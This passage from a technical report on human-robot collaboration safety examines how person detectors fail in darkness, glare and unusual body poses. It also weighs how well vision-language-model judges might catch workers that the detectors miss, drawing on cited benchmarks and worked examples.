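The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit the dummy only once, when it wore the strips, and had slowed by more than 80% before impact. Extra road lighting made no difference to the other two cars' results with the strips, so darkness alone can't explain them. Strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognize a walking person. IIHS researcher David Kidd thinks they probably confused the cars' sensors, but IIHS does not know exactly why.

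*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, followed up with four newer cars and a full set of certified high-visibility clothing. Each car made five runs per condition at 40 km/h. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy at night.

| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | **0 of 5** |
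| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

On average, the high-visibility clothing seemed to help slightly. But the Accord, which reacted in three of its five runs with ordinary clothing, never warned or braked when the dummy wore the high-visibility set. By day, it avoided the dummy in that set every time. If clothing made no difference, all three reactions would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in 12, so these runs alone are not conclusive. The IIHS result for another Honda makes chance a less likely explanation.

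Reflective tape sends light back toward its source, so it appears brightest to a camera next to the lamp, as in a car with headlights. Ceiling lights may therefore not cause the same problem at a bench. But depth cameras that have an infrared projector next to the lens could, and a reflective vest that looks unremarkable in the color image could saturate the depth image. The people most likely to wear such a vest near a robot include visitors and maintenance staff, whom the detector's developers may not have had in mind.

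### Adding a near-infrared camera

A near-infrared camera with its own lamp does not need the room lights. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that adding an infrared camera or lidar can work better in low light than enhancing the color image.

Hamad, Kangwagye and colleagues (2026), in *A Complementary Approach for Robust and Safety-Oriented Visual Tracking*, applied this idea to robot cells. They combined RGB-D cameras with an infrared tracking system originally intended for driver assistance. The RGB-D cameras estimate a nearby person's pose in detail but have a narrow field of view, which the infrared system widens. A controller uses the combined tracking data to limit the robot's motion and protect the person. In experiments with real robots, they report more accurate tracking and no unnecessary restrictions on the robot's performance.

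Infrared sensing is a partial remedy. Tracking detected people more accurately does not by itself reduce the number of people the system misses. A gearbox housing blocks infrared as well as visible light, and direct sunlight contains plenty of both. Two infrared devices in one cell might also interfere with each other, a possibility that prompted the Azure Kinect study. Infrared sensing helps the judge only if the designer gives it the infrared data too.

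### Slowing the robot when the picture is poor

Darkness makes detectors fail without any visible error. In *AegisBench*, the remaining detections mostly stayed on the right person, and the other people went undetected.

A monitor can therefore check the image quality and slow or stop the arm when it is too low. This has an advantage over adding another person detector because the check looks for a cause that could disable both layers, so it can protect a worker neither has found.

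A robot cell could use a simple brightness check like the one Feng and Zhou used to sort their test images. They classed an image as overexposed if at least 10% of its pixels were brighter than 250 on a scale of 0 to 255. They classed a remaining image as low-light if at least 95% of its pixels were darker than 30. A robot cell would need stricter limits, but software can compute both shares for every frame in far less time than a detector needs. If someone switched off the lights or opened the loading door, the arm could start to slow at the next frame. Orbbec similarly recommends that the robot move to a safe state, such as a stop, when depth data is invalid.

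An image can pass a check of its overall brightness even when a person in it is too dark to see. Suppose the camera covers 12 m² of floor and a worker is crouching in the shadow under the edge of a bench. From above, the worker takes up about 0.3 m², or 2.5% of the image. Even if all those pixels are black, the image as a whole looks well lit. Similarly, a 5% limit on missing depth pixels would not flag a 2.5% hole left by the worker's overalls.

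The designer could divide the picture into small tiles and require each tile near the arm to pass the check. The shadow would then slow the robot, but a black rubber mat or a dark tool cabinet would also slow it all day. Someone would probably exempt those tiles, and a worker in dark overalls standing in front of the cabinet would again be unprotected.

It is also hard to say how good a tile has to be. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced image contrast to almost the same value. One detector still found 39% of people in the smoke but only 6% in the dust, so no single contrast limit would have suited both.

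The judge's confidence is not a reliable substitute. Erol's compressed 7-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about ordinary photographs, but it answered only 56% correctly. A rule that stopped the arm when this model's confidence was low would almost never trigger.

A more direct check is to paint high-contrast stripes on the floor around the arm and slow the arm whenever the camera cannot see all of them. Like a stored depth image of the empty bench, the stripes would reveal a worker whom no detector recognized, and they would also reveal poor light. They would need regular cleaning.

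## Unusual body poses

A detector can miss a worker in an unusual pose even when the image is sharp and well lit. Kneeling at a low shelf, lying on the floor, climbing a ladder and bending into a machine all change the outline that the detector has learned to find. When a worker reaches around a cabinet, only an arm may be visible.

### Why detectors expect people to stand

A network learns what people look like from labeled pictures, and most of the people in them are upright. Ono (2025) reports in *HitoMi-Cam* that about 85% of the people in COCO, the dataset used to train many of the research monitors, are upright. Workplace images can also contain few people in other poses. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) collected images for robots on construction sites where crews work beneath solar panels. Only 84 of the 3,762 people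 in the final dataset, about 2%, were kneeling, squatting or bent double.

The labeling software probably made these postures look rarer than they were. It estimates the positions of each person's joints and discards anyone whose joints it cannot place with confidence. By four measures, people in low postures passed this filter a quarter to two thirds as often as everyone else. Nobody checked the discarded images by hand, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the filter seems to remove some of the examples a detector most needs.

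Software that models the body also relies on the joints being in a certain arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues' software took the direction from the ankles to the pelvis as "up". When people knelt or bent over, this direction was sometimes nearly opposite to the vertical estimated from the surrounding scene.

Another common shortcut is to use the point midway between the ankles as the person's position, as one method in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) does. With a single color camera, the software usually has to assume that this point is on the floor. Suppose a worker stands on a ladder, 2.0 m from a camera mounted 3.0 m high, with feet 0.9 m off the floor. The line from the camera through the ankles meets the floor at 2.0 × 3.0 / (3.0 − 0.9) ≈ 2.9 m, so the software places the worker 0.9 m too far away.

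Even a standing person has an unusual shape when seen from above. The same study ran a joint-finding detector on videos of pedestrians filmed from raised cameras. It detected 43% of the pedestrians in one video, 26% in another, and 9% in six frames of a third, which was filmed almost straight down. The pedestrians were small in the picture and there were only six frames in the third test, but the result may still be relevant to the bench, whose overhead camera also captures mostly heads and shoulders.

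*Strike (With) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) found that networks misclassified familiar objects in 97% of their possible poses. More than 99% of the poses that fooled one network also fooled two others trained on the same images, and 75.5% fooled an object detector trained on COCO. The objects weren't people and the networks are now obsolete, but the result was an early sign that different networks can fail on the same poses.

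### How each error changes the gap

Suppose the worker bends into a machine beside the bench with one arm stretched toward the robot. The hand is 0.5 m from the robot and the shoulder is 1.1 m away. The table compares the bench's full protective separation distance, 1.84 m, with the 0.99 m that remains without the intrusion margin.

| What the detector reports | Smallest gap measured | Limit of 1.84 m | Limit of 0.99 m |
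|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body in the right place | 0.5 m | Stops | Stops |
| Whole body, 0.8 m too far away | 1.3 m | Stops | **Full speed** |
| Body without the arm | 1.1 m | Stops | **Full speed** |
| Nobody | None | **Full speed** | **Full speed** |

The intrusion margin of 0.85 m is about the length of an outstretched arm, so a monitor that keeps it can tolerate failing to detect an arm. The systems of Bricher and Müller and of Svarny and colleagues omit the margin, so they depend on detecting every limb. If a system estimates only the forearm as farther away than it is, the effect is the same as missing it, because the shoulder becomes the nearest point. Estimating the forearm as too close causes a needless stop.

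Svarny and colleagues also deliberately ignored the legs, tracking only the upper body and hips because they assumed "standard behavior of the operator". In their fastest configuration, the arm stopped only when the worker's head came within 0.60 m of it, and slowed for other body parts. A worker lying with both feet toward the arm would be much closer to it than the system measured.

Bricher and Müller measured all three kinds of error for their four networks. The reaction times below run from the camera image to the moment the robot has slowed down.

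| What the network marks | Longest reaction time | Distance walked in that time | Depth error | Highest failure rate in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 40 cm | 7%, whole person |
| Outline of the person | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 33 cm | 0%, whole person |
| Joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 21 cm | 31%, right upper arm |
| Regions for each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 15 cm | 41%, left forearm |

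The outline network never lost the person, but it reacts more slowly than the box network, which adds 0.30 m to the required distance. The larger depth errors of these two networks come partly from the test method, which compared the nearest point of the body with a limited set of markers.

The worst failures with limbs occurred when the subject sat 5.5 m from the camera with arms stretched out. The body-part network missed the left forearm in 41% of samples, and when it found the forearm, its average error was 0.94 m. The joint network missed the forearm in only 5% of samples, but its average error was 1.74 m. Counting only missed limbs would therefore make the joint network look much safer than it was.

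The only subject stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted boxes but never knelt, lay down or climbed, so the outline network's 0% result is weak evidence of how it would perform on those last three postures.

Fitting a body template can prevent some errors in locating limbs. In Yahia, Haubeil and colleagues' *A Novel 3D Sensing Framework for Safety Monitoring in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a standard detector put a walking person's right hand at clearly wrong depths in several frames. The researchers instead fitted a template of 6,890 surface points to the whole body, which kept the hand attached to the arm and gave a much steadier distance. But they checked the template's position against a measured path only for the pelvis, not the hand. The template also can't help if the detector misses the person entirely, because the person must be detected before the template can be fitted.

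### Results for low and fallen people

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of posture by rendering the same 200 construction scenes twice, once with people standing and once with the same people in postures from their collection. Their detector found 55% of the 968 standing people, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the other postures.

A crouching person is also shorter in the picture, which might have explained the drop. The researchers therefore compared 130 people who were clear of each other and of the image edge. The difference was 29 points at normal size, and still 18 points after they shrank the standing figures to match and 25 after they enlarged the others. A second detector, which searches for whatever a text prompt names, lost about 15 points across all 968 people, though its result for the smaller group could be due to chance. The first detector's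 final training used only 200 construction photographs, so its overall 55% is not a fair estimate for a commercial product.

Changing the sensor does not solve the problem if the new data goes to a learned detector. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) used a lidar, a color camera and a thermal camera to record people standing, walking, sitting and lying down. They trained ten detectors twice, once on the full dataset and once without the people lying down. The table gives average precision for four of them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

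| Detector and sensors | Walking | Lying | Lying, with none in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint: lidar | 62.5 | 23.8 | **0.1** |
| BEVFusion: lidar and color | 62.6 | 22.3 | **0.2** |
| Thermal PointPainting: lidar and thermal | 62.3 | 2.9 | **0.0** |
| PaintFusion: all three | 68.0 | 18.4 | **0.2** |

No detector trained without examples of people lying down scored above 0.3 on them. CenterPoint's overall score fell only from 53.4 to 49.4, so a buyer who saw only that score could easily overlook the change. Adding people lying down to the training data helped, but even the best detector remained far worse at finding them than at finding people walking.

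A detection counts only if its 3D box closely matches the true one, so these scores are not miss rates. An upright box drawn around a lying person would not count but might still stop a robot arm. The people were also 5 to 30 m away, farther than a person would be from the arm at most workbenches.

Ono laid clothes on the ground outdoors to imitate casualties. The best of seven detectors trained on COCO scored 53.8% on these images, compared with up to 97.8% in ordinary scenes. The detectors often labeled the clothes as something else, such as a dog or a kite. The result shows how much they rely on shape, but it does not measure how often they would miss a fallen worker, because the clothes were empty.

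Ono's own detector classifies each pixel by how fabric reflects four bands of light, ignoring shape. It scored 93.5% on the clothes but only 34% in ordinary scenes, partly because it draws boxes around just the clothing and merges people who stand close together. It also misses clothes that reflect light much as the background does. It might be a useful backup for a shape-based detector, because its misses depend on fabric rather than posture.

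Ordinary stances also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians more often when their legs were together or when they stood side-on to the camera. A worker standing still at a bench may well be doing both.

### Postures built into the classical rules

The distance formula assumes that a person walks. Its 1.6 m/s is generous for someone crawling or kneeling, but too low for someone falling. If a person of height $L$ tips over like a rigid pole pivoting at the feet, the horizontal speed of the head peaks at

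$$v = \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{gL}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a person 1.75 m tall, this is about 2.8 m/s, well above even the 2.0 m/s that the rules prescribe at close range. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, removed all motions faster than 2.0 m/s from their test data, so their results do not cover such falls.

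The margin for reach assumes the person stays upright, with a hand at most 0.85 m ahead of the legs that a scanner detects. If a worker trips with both feet 1.9 m from the gripper, just outside the 1.84 m limit, the outstretched hands could land about 2.2 m from the feet. A scanner at shin height would detect the body only near the end of the fall, perhaps too late for the arm to stop.

The height of a scan plane also limits which postures a scanner can detect. The scanners in NIST's testbed swept the cell about 0.4 m above the floor, a suitable height for detecting a standing person's legs. The back of a person lying face down is typically only 0.2 to 0.3 m above the floor, so the beam would pass over it. Lowering the plane helps but requires a larger margin for reach.

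Radar processing can also miss a fallen person. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) shows a frame in which the manufacturer's method missed a person lying still on the floor, though it had detected the same person in an earlier frame.

### A worker lying on the floor

Suppose the arm also collects housings from a low pallet beside the bench, lowering its gripper to 0.2 m above the floor. A bearing rolls under the bench next to the pallet, and the worker lies face down to retrieve it, with their back 0.25 m above the floor. Each monitor listed in the table works alone and restarts the arm automatically once its zone seems clear.

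| Worker's position | Overhead camera with person detector | Scanner 0.4 m above the floor | Overhead depth camera that stops for any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks up to the pallet | Arm stops | Beam hits the legs; arm stops | Arm stops |
| Kneels | Detector may lose the worker | Beam hits the thighs; arm stays stopped | Arm stays stopped |
| Lies flat in the open | Detector probably loses the worker; **arm restarts** | Beam passes 0.15 m above the back; **arm restarts** | Back is 0.25 m above the floor; arm stays stopped |
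| Slides completely under the bench | No view; **arm restarts** | Beam passes above; **arm restarts** | No view; **arm restarts** |

The camera and the scanner share no hardware or software, yet both fail to detect a worker lying on the floor. A delay before restarting gives little protection. If the monitor waits 2 s after losing the worker, and the worker spends 20 s looking for the bearing, the arm can run for 18 s beside someone on the floor. If the arm never moves below bench height, it can't reach the worker while they are lying down, but they then have to stand up right beside it.

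Designers can reduce this risk without a better detector. A worker who disappears from detection in the middle of the floor is still in the cell, so the monitor can keep the arm stopped until it tracks the worker leaving or someone presses a reset button from a place with a clear view of the whole floor. Tracking fails if the worker crawled in and the system never detected them, and the reset button relies on someone looking under the bench.

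### Checking for unfamiliar poses

A monitor can also be designed to detect poses unlike those it has learned. Thumm and colleagues' system predicts where each of a person's joints could be over the next 0.4 s and keeps the robot arm out of that space. While a second check flags the person's pose as unfamiliar, the system relies on its earlier prediction.

When the detector finds no person, the system treats the situation as unfamiliar, not as proof that the cell is empty. If the worker lay down and the detector lost them, the predictions would run out after 0.4 s, and the arm would presumably stop. But the researchers assume that exactly one person is always present, and they defer the case of people entering and leaving to future work. At a bench where workers come and go, this rule would stop the arm whenever nobody was there, unless another sensor confirmed that everyone had left.

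The check for unfamiliar poses is less convincing. It separated images of people from images of tigers almost perfectly, but a kneeling worker looks far more like a standing worker than a tiger does. In the main test, it removed only 2 of 436 wrong predictions.

Thumm and colleagues estimate that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, the limit for performance level d. They combined the prediction errors for one test subject with 265 billion simulated placements of that person around a robot and found four dangerous contacts. Simulation avoids waiting millions of hours for accidents, but the result applies only to people who move like those in the recordings. They add that level d also requires safeguards such as redundant hardware, which their system lacks.

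### Stopping for anything unexplained

The main remedy is to treat any object that is not a known part of the robot or the cell as a possible person. With a depth camera, the comparison with a stored image of the empty cell takes four steps:

1. Record the depth image of the cell with nobody in it.
2. In each new image, use the robot's joint angles to work out which pixels the arm covers, and ignore those.
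3. Compare the remaining pixels with the stored image and keep those that differ by more than the camera's noise.
4. Discard specks below a minimum size, then measure the distance from the robot to the nearest point left.

The stopping rule keeps its form, but the set $D$ of detected people gives way to the set $U$ of unexplained points:

$$\text{stop if } \min_{u \in U} d_u < S_p$$

A kneeling worker, a worker on a ladder and an arm reaching around a cabinet all add points to $U$, whatever their shape. This approach predates learned detectors. Conventional zone monitors, as Svarny and colleagues describe them, react to any object above a minimum volume, and some certified 3D cameras use the same principle.

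*Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes nearly the opposite design. Its software finds people in an image, keeps the lidar points inside the box around each person and rejects the rest as background. If the detector misses the worker who is lying down, the software throws away accurate laser measurements of the worker's back.

A robot arm that stops for every object loses working time. Suppose people leave a crate, cart or tool too close to the arm ten times per shift, and each takes 90 s to clear away. The arm would stand still for 15 minutes, about 3% of an eight-hour shift. Bricher and Müller's comparison with a laser scanner does not measure this lost time, because they attribute the scanner's longer cycle times to its large intrusion margin.

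At an assembly bench the losses could be much greater, because the work repeatedly brings gearbox housings near the robot arm. Raising the minimum volume enough to exclude a housing of about 6 liters would also make the safety layer ignore a worker's whole arm, which takes up only 3 or 4 liters. Exempting the area where housings usually stand would leave a hand in that area unprotected.

Some software avoids repeated stops by adding anything that stays still to the stored background. This is dangerous near a robot. If the software accepts objects after one minute, it will treat a worker who lies unconscious for longer as part of the background. Having a person inspect the cell and approve each change would be safer.

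Recognition can still save time if the software treats every new object as a person unless it recognizes a housing in a marked place. If it failed to recognize a housing, the robot would only stop unnecessarily. The dangerous error would be mistaking a worker for a housing. A size limit would prevent that error for a whole body, but not for an arm.

Under this rule, the monitor doesn't have to recognize a body, but the sensor still has to measure part of it. A hand lying flat on the bench may be only 3 cm thick, little more than the noise of some depth cameras. Dark overalls that return no depth add no points to $U$, and neither does a worker who has slid completely under the bench. The monitor therefore also has to treat missing pixels and hidden space as occupied.

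## Whether a vision-language judge catches what the distance monitor misses

A distance monitor that has to recognize people will miss some of them, and a VLM judge may then be the only layer that can still stop the arm. How useful the judge is depends on whether it detects the people the monitor missed.

### What the whole scene could reveal

A person detector responds only to shapes like the people in its training images. A VLM can use anything in the picture, such as a boot sticking out from behind the part rack, a shadow on the floor or a gate left open. *BetterCheck* (2025), a study of VLMs for driving, describes them as a complement to detectors such as YOLO, which recognize only a short, fixed list of object types.

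Recent models also overlook less than older ones. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares scene descriptions from a decade of models. In one complex scene, an older model overlooked a flashlight that Google's Gemini found, but in another example Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a gun.

Some evidence suggests that a VLM can work out what a detector has missed. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025), YOLO sometimes missed partly hidden aircraft at airports. A VLM given YOLO's boxes and the image inferred that aircraft were missing, perhaps because parked aircraft form regular rows. A worker behind a rack isn't part of a row, so the judge would have less evidence to infer from. People are much better at such inferences than the VLMs of 2025 were. When Pothiraj and colleagues hid part of a pattern of objects, people counted the objects almost without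 error, while the models did about seven times worse on photographs.

An open gate or a missing guard panel is a useful clue only if the judge notices that something is out of place. *MissingBench-Verified* tests a similar ability with 452 photographs, each edited to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. Nine VLMs released in 2026 correctly identified the part as not visible in 40–70% of the photographs, while human annotators did so in 98%.

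### TouchSafeBench

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested how well VLMs judge the danger when a robot moves close to a person. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated indoor episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm either follows a walking person or shares a space with a person while both move objects. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human labeling.

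The researchers used 450 clips for each of two tasks, and each clip shows three moments. In the first task, the judge decides whether the robot is moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it decides whether a collision is about to happen, with at most about a second's notice. In both tasks, each of the three possible answers is correct for a third of the clips.

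The main score is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of times the model was right when it gave that answer, with recall $R$, the share of clips with that correct answer that it identified:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 values. Random guessing would score about 33% on these clips, and a model that always answered "safe" would score 17%.

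The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics. All three were current in May 2026, but newer models such as GPT-6.1 have since appeared and may do better. The table compares three kinds of input: color images from two cameras, one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head; images from those two plus two outside cameras; and an overhead map of both paths. A false alarm here is a collision warning when the robot came within 1.5 m of the person but no collision followed.

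| | Current state, Macro-F1: 2 cameras | 4 cameras | Map | False alarms: 2 cameras | 4 cameras | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | **56%** | 37% | 77% | 74% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 51% | 39% | 64% | 70% | 28% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50% | 46% | 24% | 34% | 34% | 6% |
| One human expert | 58% | **74%** | not tested | 47% | 22% | not tested |

In the early-warning task, the best model scored 51%, compared with 75% for the expert. Better prompts are unlikely to close the gap, since none of the three other prompts the researchers tried with GPT-5.5 raised its accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points. The expert scored 58% with two cameras, which shows that those views often don't contain enough evidence.

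When the robot was touching the person, the models answered correctly in 39% of clips on average, with a range of 15% to 63% across the conditions tested. These figures somewhat understate the models' value for safety, because an answer that the robot was touching furniture counted as wrong but would still have stopped the robot.

The map reduced false alarms the most, but a real robot would need people-tracking software to draw it. In the simulation, the map always showed the person. At the bench, a worker the detector missed would also be missing from the map, so the judge, despite raising fewer false alarms, would miss the same worker as the monitor.

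The models usually described the person, the wall or the furniture. Their main failure was misjudging whether the robot's body was touching or moving toward them. In clips where the robot was about to hit its surroundings, roughly half of the errors were warnings of a collision with the person instead.

A smaller test with real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people had a similar result. GPT-5.5 judged correctly whether the robot was within 1.0 m of the person wearing the camera 52% of the time, about chance level. It missed 8 of the 25 cases where the robot was that close. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24), and in 6 of the 20 images where the true distance was more than 2 m, it estimated less than 1 m. A judge this inaccurate can't replace the monitor's distance measurement, though it might still detect that someone is there.

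TouchSafeBench does not test whether a vision-language judge catches the people a detector is most likely to miss. Its simulated people mostly walk or handle objects, and it does not record which of them a person detector would find.

### Warnings from a moving robot's cameras

The November 2026 study by Farooq and colleagues has far more real data, with 34,912 camera frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots in offices and crowds. The researchers labeled the frames safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mainly by the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. They then tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

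No configuration recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The best overall accuracy was 73%, but 72% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well.

The models did better at warning in advance. The researchers counted a "potentially unsafe" answer as a warning and checked how long before each of 86 unsafe events it came. They called a warning actionable if it left the robot enough time to stop but came no more than 5 s earlier than necessary.

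| Configuration | Actionable | Too early | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, last 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, last 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, last 6 frames plus motion and laser data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With six frames, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. But its overall accuracy was only 54%, and a model that warns often will usually have warned before any given event. An early warning can still help at a bench if the arm slows and stays slow, though frequent warnings would make the work take longer.

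Adding motion and laser data helped in some settings. With 32 frames, it raised Qwen's recall of potentially unsafe situations from 31% to 50%. But if the laser data come from the safety layer's own scanner, the judge again depends on the sensor it is supposed to back up.

### Alarms caused by the sight of a person

False alarms can reveal what a judge is responding to. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two VLMs on 355 pairs of construction scenes. Each pair had the same worker and excavator, with the worker close to the machine in one scene and well clear of it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B labeled all of them so.

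Zhou could read from both models' internal activations whether the worker was near or far, and both models usually gave the near scene the higher hazard score. But the presence of a worker affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker from the picture, Qwen called only 11% of the scenes hazardous.

This bias is less of a problem for a backup layer than it seems. The monitor measures the distance to the people it detects, so the judge is useful mainly when the monitor has found nobody. The designer could ask the judge only whether any part of a person is visible, and program the arm to stop if the judge answers yes when the monitor has detected nobody. Alarms about a worker the monitor is already tracking would then no longer matter.

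False alarms in an empty cell would still matter. A judge that takes 3 s per answer can make 1,200 checks an hour, and if it wrongly reported a person in 11% of them, it would raise 132 false alarms. These probably wouldn't be spread evenly across benches, because an unchanged scene tends to get the same answer each time. A jacket hanging on a chair might keep one arm stopped all day while another bench had no false alarms.

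Small models can fail even at this simpler task. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) shows cases of small VLMs overlooking a pedestrian directly in front of a car. This matters for robots that run a small model on board to get faster answers.

### Do the judge and the detector miss the same people?

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, September 2026) presents evidence that different VLMs tend to disregard the same images. Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. For six VLMs on three sets of questions, the probabilities barely changed in 40% to 97% of cases.

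The models also tended to be insensitive on the same images. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It was 0.37 even between models from different families. Zhang also shows six questions that three of the models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, but selected them as illustrations, so they don't show how often VLMs share such errors. Insensitivity also doesn't always mean error. On one set of questions, a model was wrong on 15% of the images where blurring affected it least and 25% of those where blurring affected it most.

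In *MissingBench-Verified*, all nine models wrongly reported the removed part as visible in 73 of the 452 photographs. If the models had erred independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such photographs would be less than one. Adding a second VLM judge to a cell might therefore help much less than expected from the two models' separate scores.

Checking with a different model still helps more than asking the same one again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) studied tasks such as counting objects and choosing where to click on a screen. Checking GPT-6.1's output against a second, cheaper model caught 61% of its misses, while a second call to GPT-6.1 caught only 17%. The second model also flagged more items for checking. Shi and colleagues model each object as having a lasting tendency to be missed, which different VLMs partly share.

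These results show correlation among VLMs, but not how often a VLM misses the people that a person detector has missed, and no published study seems to have measured this directly. The nearest comparison is again in *MissingBench-Verified*, which tested three detectors that search an image for whatever a text prompt names. Two of them made the same kind of error as the VLMs, reporting the removed part in 74% and 89% of the edited photographs. The third reported it in only 10%, but it also found the part in only 17% of the originals. The researchers did not count how many individual errors the detectors shared with the VLMs, and the errors they compared were false detections rather than failures to detect something present, such as a person.

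A VLM judge and a conventional person detector are likely to share some misses, because rare postures are probably hard for any model that learned from ordinary photographs. But a VLM can also fail after its image-processing stage has captured the relevant evidence. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two older VLMs about the color, material and shape of objects. They estimate that in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's, the model had encoded the visual evidence it needed but did not use it successfully. A conventional person detector has no language stage in which to lose evidence, so it would not share misses that arise this way. This makes the two systems' errors less alike, but it also gives the judge an extra way to miss someone.

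Researchers already have a measure for this comparison. *LAION-C* (2025) uses error consistency, which compares the share of cases $p_o$ in which two systems are both right or both wrong with the share $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A value of 0 means the two layers agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. In the invented bench log of 10,000 encounters, $p_o$ is 0.9864 and $p_e$ is 0.9802, so $\kappa$ is about 0.31. *LAION-C* found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for image-recognition models and people. For a safety layer, the share of the monitor's misses that the judge catches is still more useful than $\kappa$, which also counts all the easy encounters that both layers get right.

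### Raw images or a detector's report

The designer has more control over what the judge receives than over how it was trained. A judge that receives the raw image might notice the crouching worker the detector missed, but one that receives only the detector's list cannot.

If the judge receives both the image and the detector's report, the report can influence its answer. *MissingBench-Verified* gave each model a simulated detector report listing the part as "NOT DETECTED", with a confidence of 0.03.

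| When the model received the report | Average share of correct "not visible" answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 51% |
| Before the question | 58% |
| After its first answer, with a request to reconsider | 66% |

The report was true in every case, so following it improved the score. When the report came after the first answer, each model changed between 25 and 140 wrong answers to "not visible" and at most 10 answers the other way, but 44–85% of the models' initial errors remained. The late report's larger effect may come partly from the request to reconsider.

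At the bench, the judge is needed when the report "no person detected" is false. The experiment did not include false reports, so it can't show how often one would change a judge's correct answer to a wrong one. But it did make the models more likely to answer that something was absent. Given a false report, some judges would probably still answer that a worker is present, and others would change their answer.

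In *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026), a VLM reviews construction-site video twice, first without any detector output and then with the detector's boxes and confidence scores drawn on it. In the second review, the VLM is instructed to treat a score of at least 0.70 as strong evidence and to require separate visual confirmation for anything below 0.40 before the system reports a violation.

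That order preserves an independent first look, but the second review is meant to remove unsupported violation reports. In a robot cell, removing a report is dangerous if it was the only sign of a worker the detector missed. The designer could keep the first step and let any sighting of a person in the raw image stop the arm, even if the detector found no one. The judge could still use the detector's list for other questions, such as which worker is closest to the knife.

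### Which misses the judge could recover

The table is for a setup in which the judge receives the raw image from the same overhead camera as the monitor, and the arm stops if the judge reports a person while the monitor's list is empty. The assessments are judgments based on the evidence so far, because nobody has measured these cases side by side.

| Why the monitor fails | What the judge has to work with | Chance that the judge helps |
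|---|---|---|
| The worker crouches or lies in the open and scores below the detector's threshold | A clear view of the body | Good, if the worker stays there for several seconds |
| A housing hides all but a boot | A small part of the body | Uncertain |
| The detector finds the worker but not the outstretched arm | A clear view of the worker | Low, because the monitor's list already contains the worker |
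| A calibration error places the worker too far away | A normal image, but no reliable distance | Low, for the same reason |
| The rack hides the worker completely | Indirect clues at most, such as an open gate | Very low |
| The room is dark or glare washes out the worker | Little or no contrast | Low, since VLMs lose accuracy in poor light too |
| The worker walks quickly into the arm's path | A clear view, but too little time | Almost none with a 3 s answer |

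Stopping for every visible person would protect against the overlooked arm and the wrong distance, but the robot could then never work beside anyone. The designer could instead compare the number of people in the judge's answer with the number on the list. That would reveal a second worker whom the detector had missed, but not an overlooked arm or an error in position.

The judge's delay matters least when the arm is already stopped. For the worker who lies down to look for a bearing, the designer could keep the arm stopped until the judge finds no person in an image taken after the monitor lost the worker. Each restart would take about 3 s longer, so 60 restarts in a shift would add about three minutes. The arm would stay stopped for the whole search if the judge detected the worker in every check. But if the worker had slid completely under the bench, the image would show an empty floor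 and the arm would restart.

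## Laser scanners and light curtains as a separate check

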